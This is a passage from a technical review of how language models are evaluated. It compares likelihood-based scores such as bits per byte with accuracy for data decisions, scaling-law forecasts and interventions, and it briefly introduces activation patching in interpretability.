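| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51.0 → 90.0 | 11.9 → 1.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0 → 76.7 | 38.6 → 5.9 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3 → 95.3 | 23.6 → 1.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 6.1 → 25.1 | 74.3 → 95.7 | 9.2 → 7.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89.0 → 92.0 | 4.3 → 0.4 |
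| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 → 48.0 | 55.0 → 80.0 | 0.4 → 1.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 5.5 → 41.9 | 68.7 → 65.7 | 3.6 → 5.9 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 3.6 → 2.5 | 64.7 → 55.0 | 67.1 → 12.9 |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82.0 → 83.0 | 3.5 → 18.6 |
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7 → 61.7 | 7.6 → 27.8 |

The gains are largest where small models almost never produce a correct answer. On GSM8K and Minerva MATH, using accuracy to choose between text datasets works no better than chance, but bits per byte still differs between these models.

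Heineman and colleagues report that decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, but their full results show that this figure includes ties. Decision accuracy rose on 25 benchmarks, stayed the same on two and fell on three (CommonsenseQA, BBH and PIQA, a test of physical common sense). The drop on PIQA means little because it was only two pairs out of 300, but BBH lost 29 pairs.

A higher signal-to-noise ratio does not guarantee better decisions. On CommonsenseQA, the ratio rose almost eightfold while decision accuracy fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the ratio rose from 1.5 to 64.8, but decision accuracy reached only 62.3%. The small models differed clearly and consistently in the probability they assigned to the correct answers, but the larger models often ranked in a different order.

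Averaging several benchmarks can also reduce the advantage. In a comparison with 60-million-parameter models, the average of all 30 usual scores had a decision accuracy of 62%, against 69% for average bits per byte. When the researchers averaged the last five checkpoints of both the small and the large models, decision accuracy rose to 77% for the usual scores but only to 71% for bits per byte. One likely reason is that bits per byte is much higher on some benchmarks than on others. At 13 billion parameters, the published errors imply values of about 4.8 for BBH and 4.4 for DROP, a reading test, but only 0.15 to 1.2 for the other 28. A simple average could therefore depend largely on BBH and DROP, which are also among the least predictable benchmarks. Dividing each benchmark's scores by their spread between models before averaging would avoid this.

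In two other experiments, Heineman and colleagues tried to improve the benchmarks themselves. Using only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full test. They suspect that the discarded subjects contain more faulty questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with the most errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because about seven would be expected there by chance. They also found that most of the benefit of adding questions came from the first thousand or so. A generated benchmark with about 30,000 questions varied more between checkpoints than 300 questions from ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions.

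### Predicting likelihood or predicting correct answers

*Signal and Noise* defines decision accuracy using the same score for the small and large models, and its appendix reports results for bits per byte and the usual scores separately. The 90% decision accuracy for Minerva MATH therefore means that bits per byte at 150 million parameters predicts how models rank on bits per byte at one billion. It does not show that bits per byte at the smaller size predicts which of the larger models will solve more problems.

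The difference matters because the text a model is trained on can affect likelihood in ways that have little to do with solving problems. Some of the 25 text collections contain no code or no mathematics. A model trained on little mathematical notation will assign low probability to every written solution, whatever the model's size. This would produce a large signal and a stable order even if none of the models could solve any problems.

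Magnusson and colleagues ran the more demanding test in DataDecide. They used the probability that small models assigned to the correct answers to predict the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models. They normalised the probabilities by length instead of using bits per byte, but both scores measure the probability a model assigns to the correct answer.

On ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the probability of the correct answer was at least as good a predictor as accuracy at most small sizes, and clearly better on five. The strongest result was on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, where the accuracy of small models predicted almost nothing, but the probability they gave to correct programs predicted which text collection was better about 80% of the time. Likelihood scores from small models can therefore help predict future accuracy when the accuracy of those models does not.

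The same approach failed on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and Minerva MATH, where predictions stayed close to chance with every score Magnusson and colleagues tried. The share of correct predictions rose above 80% only when they also replaced the large models' accuracy with the probability of the correct answer. They leave open whether this replacement can be justified.

Likelihood may still be informative about mathematical ability despite this failure. Models with one billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens, solve very few of these problems, so their order by accuracy may be mostly noise, which no score can predict. A better test would use target models large enough to solve a fair share of the problems. Until someone runs that test, the gain on Minerva MATH from 51% to 90% is evidence that the measurement is more stable, but its connection with correct answers remains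 unproven.

The advantage of likelihood also disappeared as the small models approached the size of the large ones. Once the small experiment used more than about a tenth of the large one's computation, accuracy tended to predict better, as did scores that subtract or divide by the probability of the wrong options. The plain probability of the correct answer sometimes became a worse predictor, which is a reason for researchers who can test the model they care about not to rely on it alone.

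### Why the forecast errors are hard to compare

For the forecasts in the last column, the researchers fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from a model's size and the amount of its training data. They first estimated bits per byte, L, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the small models. A second step then converted L into a forecast of accuracy using an S-shaped curve, also fitted to data. Errors in either step can affect the accuracy forecast, whereas a forecast of bits per byte needs only the first step.

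Heineman and colleagues report that bits per byte has a lower relative error than the usual score on 73.3% of the benchmarks, or 22 of 30, but their full table shows 23. The seven exceptions all test knowledge or reasoning, and SQuAD and Jeopardy are by far the worst. Each error comes from a single 13-billion-parameter model and depends on details of the fit. Another table in the appendix gives the usual score's error as 3.2% instead of 7.6% on SQuAD, and 20.6% instead of 38.6% on GSM8K.

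Relative errors in different units are also not comparable, because they depend on how far the true value is from zero. In the second table, the forecast for Minerva MATH missed the usual score by 1.08 percentage points. The model solved about 7.1% of the problems, so the relative error is 15.3%. If the forecast had been for the share of problems the model failed to solve, the same miss would have been a relative error of 1.2%. That is slightly lower than the 1.5% for bits per byte, so which measure has the smaller relative error depends on whether one counts successes or failures.

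The exception on SQuAD partly reflects the same effect. The model's answers averaged only about 0.15 bits per byte, so a forecast error of 0.05 is a relative error of 32%. The forecast of the usual score was off by 2.8 points out of 86.7, or 3.2%, but the same error is 21% of the 13.3 points between that score and 100. Against that 21%, the relative error for bits per byte is about 1.5 times as large, rather than ten times.

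A fairer comparison would divide each error by the spread between large models on the same score, since a forecast is useful only if its error is smaller than the differences it is meant to predict. On SQuAD, the best and worst downloadable models trained with similar computation differed by 4.4% of their average score, so an error of 3.2% is about three quarters of that range. The published spreads for large models cover only the usual scores, so they don't show whether bits per byte would do better by this measure.

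### Noise between checkpoints and noise between items

A researcher cannot use a ratio of 88.6 to work out how many questions are needed, because the noise in it comes from changes in the model during training, and every checkpoint answers the same questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang objects that variation between runs, random seeds or training steps leaves out data noise. A model that had stopped changing and always gave the same answers would have no noise by this measure, even on a benchmark of 20 questions.

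Wang directs the objection at earlier studies, but it also applies to checkpoint noise. In one of those studies, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds. They also reported a signal-to-noise ratio, but they divided a single model's score by the variation between seeds. This ratio shows whether a score is stable, not whether it separates models. If every model scored 25% by guessing, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the ratio would be 50. Heineman and colleagues found that a model's noise did not predict decision accuracy unless it was combined with a measure of the spread between models.

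*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on open models for Portuguese, still uses the older kind of ratio. It screens benchmarks by the average score divided by its standard deviation over the checkpoints of a three-billion-parameter model. It also checks whether scores correlate with training time, a test that a benchmark stuck at 25% would fail. Only three benchmarks, all based on Brazilian exams, did reasonably well on both.

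Heineman and colleagues used checkpoints to avoid the expense of repeated training, and they found with 20 additional models that checkpoint noise is a good substitute for the noise between training runs. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise explained 82% of the variation in noise from the starting parameters and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. They write on the institute's website that earlier work concentrated on the standard error from sample size, while they wanted to measure how the model itself varies. Scores on a benchmark such as BoolQ can have a small standard error and still fluctuate strongly from one checkpoint to the next.

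Both positions are reasonable, but for different claims. A developer who wants to know whether the current ranking on MBPP will hold for a larger model is using the same questions, so the choice of questions matters less. Someone who claims that one text collection makes models better at programming in general needs to include data noise. Wang accepts training curves as evidence where prediction noise dominates, but bits per byte involves no sampling, so data noise is likely to make up a larger share of the noise.

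The ratios in the table also don't measure how much the effect of a steering vector or new prompt varies across items, so an intervention study still needs its own pilot.

### The dispute over sudden jumps in ability

Much of the interest in continuous scores comes from an earlier debate. Wei and colleagues (2022) described abilities that seemed absent in small models and appeared only in models trained with large amounts of computation. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that all-or-nothing scoring can produce such jumps, and that continuous scores often improve more steadily and predictably.

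To see how this can happen, suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. The table shows what happens as larger models give each correct token a higher probability.

| Probability per token | Probability of the whole answer | Log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.006 | −5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | −3.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | −2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | −1.1 |

The share of correct answers stays near zero and then climbs quickly, while the log-likelihood rises by a similar amount at each step.

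Later training curves in *Signal and Noise* support the explanation, with bits per byte improving smoothly on many benchmarks where accuracy is flat. This smooth improvement does not tell a developer when accuracy will start to rise, however. On a 500-problem subset of Minerva MATH, the scaling law predicted the large model's bits per byte to within 0.7%. The accuracy forecast, which adds the S-shaped curve as a second step, was off by 17 percentage points, though the model solved only about 6% of the problems. Averaging the last five checkpoints of the small models reduced the error to 1.8 points, so the second step is very sensitive to the data it relies on.

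Even gradual changes in probability can therefore produce a jump in accuracy that is difficult to predict. The jump is real for users, because an answer with one wrong token may be useless to them.

### Larger models and recent practice

Accuracy is at less of a disadvantage once models can solve some of the problems. Heineman and colleagues calculated signal-to-noise ratios for the usual scores at four larger training budgets, comparing at least eight downloadable models at each. If eight models were equally good, noise alone would give a ratio of about 2.8.

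| Benchmark, usual score | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| GSM8K | 3.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Minerva MATH | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The mathematics and programming benchmarks become useful at about seven billion parameters, while the easier ones stop separating models as scores approach the maximum. The downloadable models differ in much more than their training data, so these ratios are not directly comparable with those from DataDecide. The ratios do suggest that the large gains from using bits per byte in mathematics and programming occur mainly for models that can hardly solve the problems yet.

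Recent model development mostly uses likelihood in this way. *Olmo 3*, from the same institute, uses bits per byte for decisions with models below about one billion parameters. It measures this on a "Base Easy" set of tests, which includes versions of MBPP in 17 programming languages, and uses a separate "Base Main" set for decisions about the final training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports bits per byte on 19 tasks because models of the sizes it studies often score near chance on multiple-choice questions, and it cites Heineman and colleagues for this choice. The method has spread, but neither paper is an independent replication.

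*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* still uses accuracy as the target. It also uses the DataDecide models and tests other quantities measured on small models, but it checks every prediction against benchmark performance at one billion parameters. This design is safer if the goal is ultimately correct answers.

*Signal and Noise* and DataDecide evaluate only base models, so the largest remaining gap in the evidence concerns instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning changes the style and format of answers, so a model could become more helpful while the likelihood it assigns to a fixed reference answer falls. Before using bits per byte on such models, a researcher should check that it ranks models with clearly different abilities in the same order as accuracy does.

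## When does a rise in log-likelihood mean a better answer?

Likelihood scores can detect small effects with few items, but the effect may not be the one the researcher cares about. An intervention can raise the log-likelihood of the reference answer by changing the phrasing or format the model is likely to use, or how confident it is. Adding more items can't show whether the score is valid, meaning that it reflects the ability researchers take it to measure.

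### A higher log-likelihood and a worse answer

In this invented example, an intervention makes the correct answer more probable but helps its strongest rival more.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Probability of the strongest rival | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| Probability of all other text | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.45 |
| Log-likelihood of the correct answer (nats) | −1.61 | −1.20 | +0.41 |
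| Margin (nats) | −0.22 | −0.69 | −0.47 |
| Mark | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log-likelihood rises by 0.41 nats while the margin falls by 0.47, and the answer stays wrong. The log-likelihood is the log of the total probability on the two answers plus the log of the correct answer's share of that total. The total doubles from 0.45 to 0.90, which adds 0.69 nats. Only the share depends on which of the two answers the model prefers, and it falls from 0.44 to 0.33, which subtracts 0.29 nats.

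A change of format alone can have this effect. Suppose a question has two answer options but the original prompt contains only the question, so the model gives more than half of its probability to other openings, such as "The" or "It is". If the researcher then lists the options in the prompt, the model almost always begins with one of them. Both options become more probable, whether or not the model has got better at choosing between them.

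Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measured this effect in six models. One question asked the model to complete "kinetics change stored energy into" with snacks, naps, kites or warmth. They presented questions alone, with the options in a sentence, or with lettered options to be answered by letter. With lettered options and one worked example in the prompt, every model assigned nearly 100% of the probability to the options.

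Accuracy did not follow the same pattern. Two models trained only to predict text, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the format that put the least probability on the options. On the exam questions of MMLU, the rank correlation between accuracy and the total probability on the options was −0.84 for both. It was close to 1 for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had also been trained to follow instructions. The sign of the correlation depended on the model, which matters more than the individual values because all six models are now old.

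Listing the four answer options without the question raised their total probability on MMLU from 0% to 67% on average, or about 17% per option. The log-likelihood of the correct answers almost certainly rose greatly, but accuracy was 24% with the list and 30% without it, both near the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question then raised the total probability by only 3 percentage points but accuracy by 12.

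Format can also change the measured gap between two models. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, in two formats. Mistral-7B was 6.6 points ahead of Llama-2-7B when the researchers scored the text of each answer, and 29.6 points ahead when they listed lettered options. An intervention that helps a model use lettered options could therefore look like a gain in scientific knowledge.

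### Confidence without better choices

A model can become more confident without changing any of its choices. Suppose a model answers two-option questions and always gives its preferred option a probability of 0.60. An intervention that doubles all the margins raises this probability to 0.69. The ranking of the options stays the same on every item, so accuracy does not change.

The effect on the average log-likelihood depends on how often the model was already right. On an easy benchmark where it gets 80% of the items right, the average rises from −0.59 to −0.53 nats, so the change looks like an improvement. On a harder benchmark where it gets 50% right, the average falls from −0.71 to −0.77 nats, so the same change looks harmful.

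Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out how much accuracy has to change to offset a change in confidence. They assume that a model has the same confidence c in its chosen option on every item. With accuracy a, the average log-likelihood is then

a × ln(c) + (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

If a model with 50% accuracy becomes more confident, moving from 0.60 to 0.80, its accuracy has to reach 64.6% before its average log-likelihood improves. A gain of 14 percentage points in accuracy would therefore lower the average log-likelihood. For a model with 80% accuracy, the same increase in confidence improves the average log-likelihood even if accuracy drops to 74%.

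Real models are not equally confident about every item, so Veličković and colleagues also trained a small transformer to decide whether a bit string contains an odd number of ones. They compared checkpoints saved every 100 steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the length used in training, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so checkpoints with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest perplexities. This is a single artificial task, but many interventions also move a model away from its training conditions.

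A researcher can remove a uniform change in confidence by fitting a temperature separately for each condition on held-out items, choosing the value that maximizes average log-likelihood. In the example with doubled margins, the fitted temperature would also double, and the apparent effect would disappear.

Averaging over tokens can also hide an error in a long answer. Suppose a model has to copy 1,000 bits and gives the correct bit a probability of 0.999 at every position but one, where it gives 0.01. The mean log-probability is −0.0056 nats per token, close to the maximum of 0, yet the model copies the string correctly only 0.4% of the time. Veličković and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of transformers, if a model can copy one string confidently at any length, then at sufficient lengths there are strings that differ from it by a single bit and that the model copies wrongly, with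 almost the same average score. Tests with Gemma 3 4B, a small general-purpose model, showed the same trend with more noise. The summed log-likelihood does not dilute the error, because the bit given a probability of 0.01 still lowers the total by 4.6 nats.

### Other wordings and familiar wordings

An earlier example showed the probability of a correct answer moving from "tungsten" to "wolfram". Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how splitting probability between wordings of the same answer can reverse a model's apparent choice. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" came out ahead, although the model's knowledge had not changed.

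Wiegreffe and colleagues show that other wordings cannot change which option is chosen if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options. Even if all of that remaining probability went to the second option, the first would still be more probable. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remainder of 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20.

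The intervention in the first table looks worse under this condition. Before the intervention, the remainder was 0.55 and the gap was 0.05. If other wordings of the correct answer had a probability of 0.15, the model favoured the correct answer by 0.35 to 0.25. After the intervention, the gap of 0.30 exceeds the remainder of 0.10, so the model definitely prefers the wrong answer. The model may therefore have switched from the correct answer to the wrong one even though the log-likelihood of the reference answer rose.

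Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to add up the probabilities of known variants, as *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) does for "red" and "Red" with and without a space in front. This handles trivial variants but not whole sentences that express the same answer. Holtzman and colleagues recommend the other remedy, correcting for a neutral prompt. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7% but lowered it on ARC Easy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that the correction helped when the prompt did not list the options, and generally hurt the models that benefited from seeing them. The corrected score is therefore better used alongside the original score than as a replacement for it.

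The log-likelihood of a reference answer can rise simply because its wording has become more familiar to the model. Suppose a reference answer is a 30-token sentence copied from an encyclopaedia, and only one token, a date, carries the fact being tested. Fine-tuning on other encyclopaedia articles raises the log-probability of each of the other 29 tokens by 0.02 nats and lowers that of the date by 0.30 nats. The log-likelihood of the sentence rises by 0.28 nats, although the model has become less likely to give the correct date. Short reference answers reduce this problem, as does scoring only the tokens that carry the fact.

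Some evidence suggests that probable text is not the same as good text. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) found that, across 8,005 conference papers, reviewers gave slightly higher ratings to those that were less predictable to language models. The correlation was as low as 0.03 for some models, so predictability explains almost none of the variation in ratings. The finding is a reason not to use likelihood as a general measure of quality, but short factual answers are a very different case.

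### First tokens and the text of a chat model

For multiple-choice questions, researchers often compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. This works poorly with chat models, which tend to start with a sentence. Suppose a model begins with "The" 97% of the time, "A" 2% of the time and "B" 1% of the time. The first-token method records A as the model's choice, even though the model may nearly always continue "The" with "correct answer is B". The method uses only 3% of the probability, and some of that may come from replies in which "A" is an article.

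*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token choices heavily misrepresented the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote. The mismatch was especially concerning on sensitive topics, where models often refuse to answer. First-token choices also depended more on the prompt's format and were more biased towards certain options. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more robust to various changes in the questions. For Mistral, the only tested model whose first-token choices matched its written answers, the two methods were about equally robust.

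Scoring a complete answer avoids some of this trouble. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, reject first-token probabilities for this reason and compare the log-likelihoods of whole candidate answers with equal numbers of tokens. But the score of a complete answer still includes its first token, and instruction tuning can make the opening of a reply extremely predictable. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports an experiment that forced models to start their solutions to school mathematics problems with a less probable token. The instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B-it assigned a probability of 0.995 to its most probable first token and about 3 in 10 million to its twentieth most probable, a difference of roughly 15 nats. Its solutions were about equally likely to be correct with either token, but for the base version of the model, accuracy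 fell from 70% with the most probable token to 55% with the twentieth.

A difference of 15 nats is 150 times the average effect in the running example. If an intervention changes how a chat model tends to start its replies, the change in log-likelihood on the first token of the reference answer could easily outweigh the changes on all later tokens. One solution is to supply the opening, for instance by starting the model's reply with "The answer is" and scoring only what follows. This also hides refusals, because a model that would have declined to answer can no longer do so. Researchers who use this method should separately count refusals in replies generated without the supplied opening.

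### How log-likelihood turns into accuracy

The dispute over sudden jumps in ability led some of the same researchers to ask why accuracy on multiple-choice tests was still so hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely each item's score followed the amount of computation used to train the model, across five families of base models and twelve benchmarks.

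They converted the log-likelihood of the correct option to accuracy in three steps. They exponentiated it, normalised the result over the listed options and checked whether the correct option had the highest probability. On ARC Challenge, the correlation between log-likelihood and training computation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the items. Exponentiating did not change the correlations, because they were based on ranks and exponentiating preserves the order of the models. After normalisation, only 40% of the items had a correlation above 0.75. The Brier score correlated with training computation about as strongly as the normalised probability did, and accuracy correlated less strongly.

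The loss occurs where the wrong options enter the calculation. If the correct option on a four-option question has a probability of 0.4, the model is right when the other three have 0.2 each but wrong when one of them has 0.6. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability of wrong options also tended to rise with training computation, but that it varied by several orders of magnitude at any given probability of the correct option. These variations do not cancel in an average over many items, because a shift from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is about as probable as the correct option.

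The unnormalised log-likelihood of the correct answer follows compute most closely, but this does not make it the best measure of ability. Models with more training become better at predicting all plausible answers, including wrong ones, so part of the smooth rise in log-likelihood reflects knowledge of what an answer looks like. The score is more regular partly because it leaves out the comparison between correct and wrong answers, which determines whether the model is marked correct.

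The later DataDecide results fit this reading, since scores that accounted for the wrong options tended to predict better as the small models approached the size of the large ones. For an intervention on a single model, it makes sense to report both the log-likelihood and the margin. When both rise, a format effect is a much less likely explanation, though a margin measured against one rival answer doesn't cover the others.

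### Are the answers a model finds probable also correct?

In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) provide the broadest recent data on how an answer's probability relates to its correctness. They tested models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on six benchmarks, using eight ways of generating answers. They compared each answer's log-probability with whether it was correct.

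This differs from the likelihood of a reference answer. In the example about Australia's capital, an intervention that makes the model more confident in its own answer, "Sydney", usually makes the reference answer, "Canberra", less probable, because less probability is left for other answers. Zenn and Geiping's results therefore don't directly show whether a rise in reference likelihood means a better answer, but they do show how much the relation between probability and correctness depends on what one compares.

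Within a benchmark, answers to which a model assigned higher probability were usually correct more often. This correlation was strongest on MATH500. Models with training beyond text prediction showed mostly positive correlations on all six benchmarks. Base models varied more and had negative correlations on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its reply. How the answers were generated made little difference. Correlations were lower on tasks where models were less accurate, so probability was least informative there.

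The correlations look stronger than they would for individual answers because Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers into ten groups by log-probability and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so the correlation can be nearly perfect even when many answers with high log-probability are wrong.

Among repeated answers to the same question, the relation between log-likelihood and correctness mostly disappeared. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, except on MATH500, where they were positive on average. Changing the settings of a generation method almost always produced more probable answers, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

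The likely reason is that easy questions get answers that are both probable and correct. This creates a correlation across questions even if probability cannot separate good answers from bad ones on any single question. An intervention study compares conditions on the same questions, so this correlation is weak evidence that a change in the score means a change in correctness. The main experiments covered models with up to eight billion parameters and answers of up to 3,072 tokens, without extended reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

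### Testing whether a score is valid

Several tests can show that a likelihood score does not measure what a researcher wants, though no single test establishes that it does. Each test rules out different explanations, and published studies have run versions of all of them, though often for other purposes.

The most direct test is to check whether log-likelihood agrees with accuracy where accuracy is precise. In the running example, greedy marks need about 1,500 items to detect the effect. A researcher could collect that many once, confirm that log-likelihood and accuracy move in the same direction, and then use smaller samples to compare variants of the intervention. However, agreement in one setting does not guarantee agreement in another. In the two results with strings of bits, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 at one length, but the relation reversed at another. Agreement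 is also hardest to check on items that the model almost never gets right, which is where log-likelihood is most useful.

A score should also respond to a change that everyone accepts as an improvement. In *Log probability scores provide a closer match to human plausibility judgments*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues tested whether models could tell which of two contexts suits a sentence about social relations. The log-probability method was right in 72% of cases with the older GPT-2 XL, 79% with the 7-billion-parameter MPT model and 82% with the 30-billion-parameter version. When the researchers instead asked the models to pick the better context by number, all of them scored between 49% and 53%, so only the log-probability method registered the improvement. Researchers could run a similar test in their own study by adding to the prompt a passage that contains the answer. Passing this test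 shows that the score is sensitive, but not that it is specific. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, for example, wrong options also became more probable with more training.

If an intervention has an effect, a larger dose should usually have a larger effect. With the steering vector at half, full and double strength, one might expect gains of 0.05, 0.10 and a little under 0.20 nats, and a loss of about 0.10 nats when the vector is reversed. An erratic pattern suggests noise or a side effect. A regular pattern is only limited evidence of better answers, because an irrelevant effect can also grow with the dose. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave models 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 worked examples, the total probability on the answer options generally rose with the number of examples, while accuracy hardly changed. Strong steering can also damage the model, so a gain at low strength may be real even if it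 turns into a loss at high strength.

A sham intervention should not change the score. The sham could be a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, or an added sentence that matches the real one in length and style but has no bearing on the question. One sham is not enough, since a single random vector may happen to raise or lower the score. With 20, the researcher can see whether the real effect stands out from the typical effect of disturbing the model. The comparison does not show why the real vector works, and the vector could still be raising the score by changing the answer's format.

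To help answer that question, a researcher can keep the real intervention and score mismatched references, which are answers that should not gain from it. In the first table, the correct answer gains 0.41 nats but its rival gains 0.88, so the model favors the correct answer less than before relative to its rival. The mismatched answers must be chosen with care. If an intervention makes a model more likely to mention Australian cities, "Canberra" will gain on "tungsten" even if the model still favors "Sydney" as the capital. Answers borrowed from other items can reveal a general change in style or format, but testing whether the model chooses better requires a plausible wrong answer to the same question.

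Ivanova and colleagues built such a comparison into their items. They scored "Aalok and Ben are friends" after a sentence in which the two like each other and after one in which they hate each other, and did the same for "Aalok and Ben are enemies". Comparing each sentence only with itself in a different context cancels out the effects of length and word frequency. The test cannot distinguish a model that understands the situation from one that relies on simple associations between words, such as "like" and "friends".

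Another check is to remove the question and measure accuracy without it. Holtzman and colleagues did this with BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. A GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters was right 58.5% of the time when given the passage and question, and 62.2% of the time without them. Even the largest model reached only 62.5% with the full text. On CommonsenseQA, the same large model scored 61.0% with the question and 16.3% without it, so the question clearly mattered. A benchmark that fails this check is a poor measure of question answering, even if it detects the effect of an intervention precisely.

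The last test repeats the scoring with paraphrased reference answers. If three wordings of each answer show average gains of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.10 nats, the effect probably does not depend on the wording. If the gains are 0.30, 0.02 and −0.05 nats, with the largest for the benchmark's original wording, the model may have become more familiar with that text, perhaps because it was in the training data. The wordings should differ in length and style as well as vocabulary, since a shift towards formal language could raise the log-likelihood of three formal sentences. The wordings can also all share the same factual mistake.

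Someone has to confirm that the paraphrases mean the same thing. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem of evaluating language models, because the best automatic tools for judging whether two texts are equivalent are language models themselves. For a pilot with a few dozen short answers, a person can check the paraphrases by hand.

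## How does the choice of score change what interpretability experiments find?

Interpretability researchers try to find out which parts of a model produce a given behaviour by changing one part at a time and measuring what happens to the output. Most single changes have too little effect to alter the answer, so researchers usually record a continuous score. The choice of score affects how many prompts an experiment needs, and it can also change which parts of the model researchers identify from the same runs.

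### Patching one prompt

The standard method is activation patching, which replaces an activation (a value the model computes on the way to its output) with the corresponding activation from another run. Most language models are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total.

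Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". A researcher who wants to know whether a particular head matters runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads this sentence, and the researcher saves the head's output.
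2. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the correct next word is now "John".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher replaces the head's output with the saved one.

If "Mary" gains on "John" in the third run, the head probably carries information about which name should come next. The researcher then repeats the third run for every other head. With invented numbers, the result for one head might look like this:

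| | Clean run | Corrupted run | Patched run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "John" | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Margin of "Mary" over "John" (nats) | +3.00 | −3.00 | −1.50 |

Both names are single tokens, so the margin equals the logit difference, which is what these studies call it. To make effects comparable, researchers divide the change from the corrupted run by the whole gap between the corrupted and clean runs:

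normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For the logit difference, this is 1.50 / 6.00, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The same formula applied to the probability of "Mary" gives 0.07 / 0.57, or 0.12, so the head looks about half as important. Measured by accuracy, the head has no effect, because the model still answers "John".

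Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions can give different results. If a behaviour needs both head A and head B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does no harm. An effect of zero in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a head is irrelevant, whichever score is used.

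### Where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues (2022) proposed that a model recalls facts mainly in its middle MLP layers, while it processes the last token of the subject ("Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in"). Zhang and Nanda re-examined this in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted the subject either by swapping it for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", or by adding random noise to the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. They patched MLP outputs at every token position, five neighbouring layers at a time.

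They then summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the result by the corresponding sum for the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token matters more.

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

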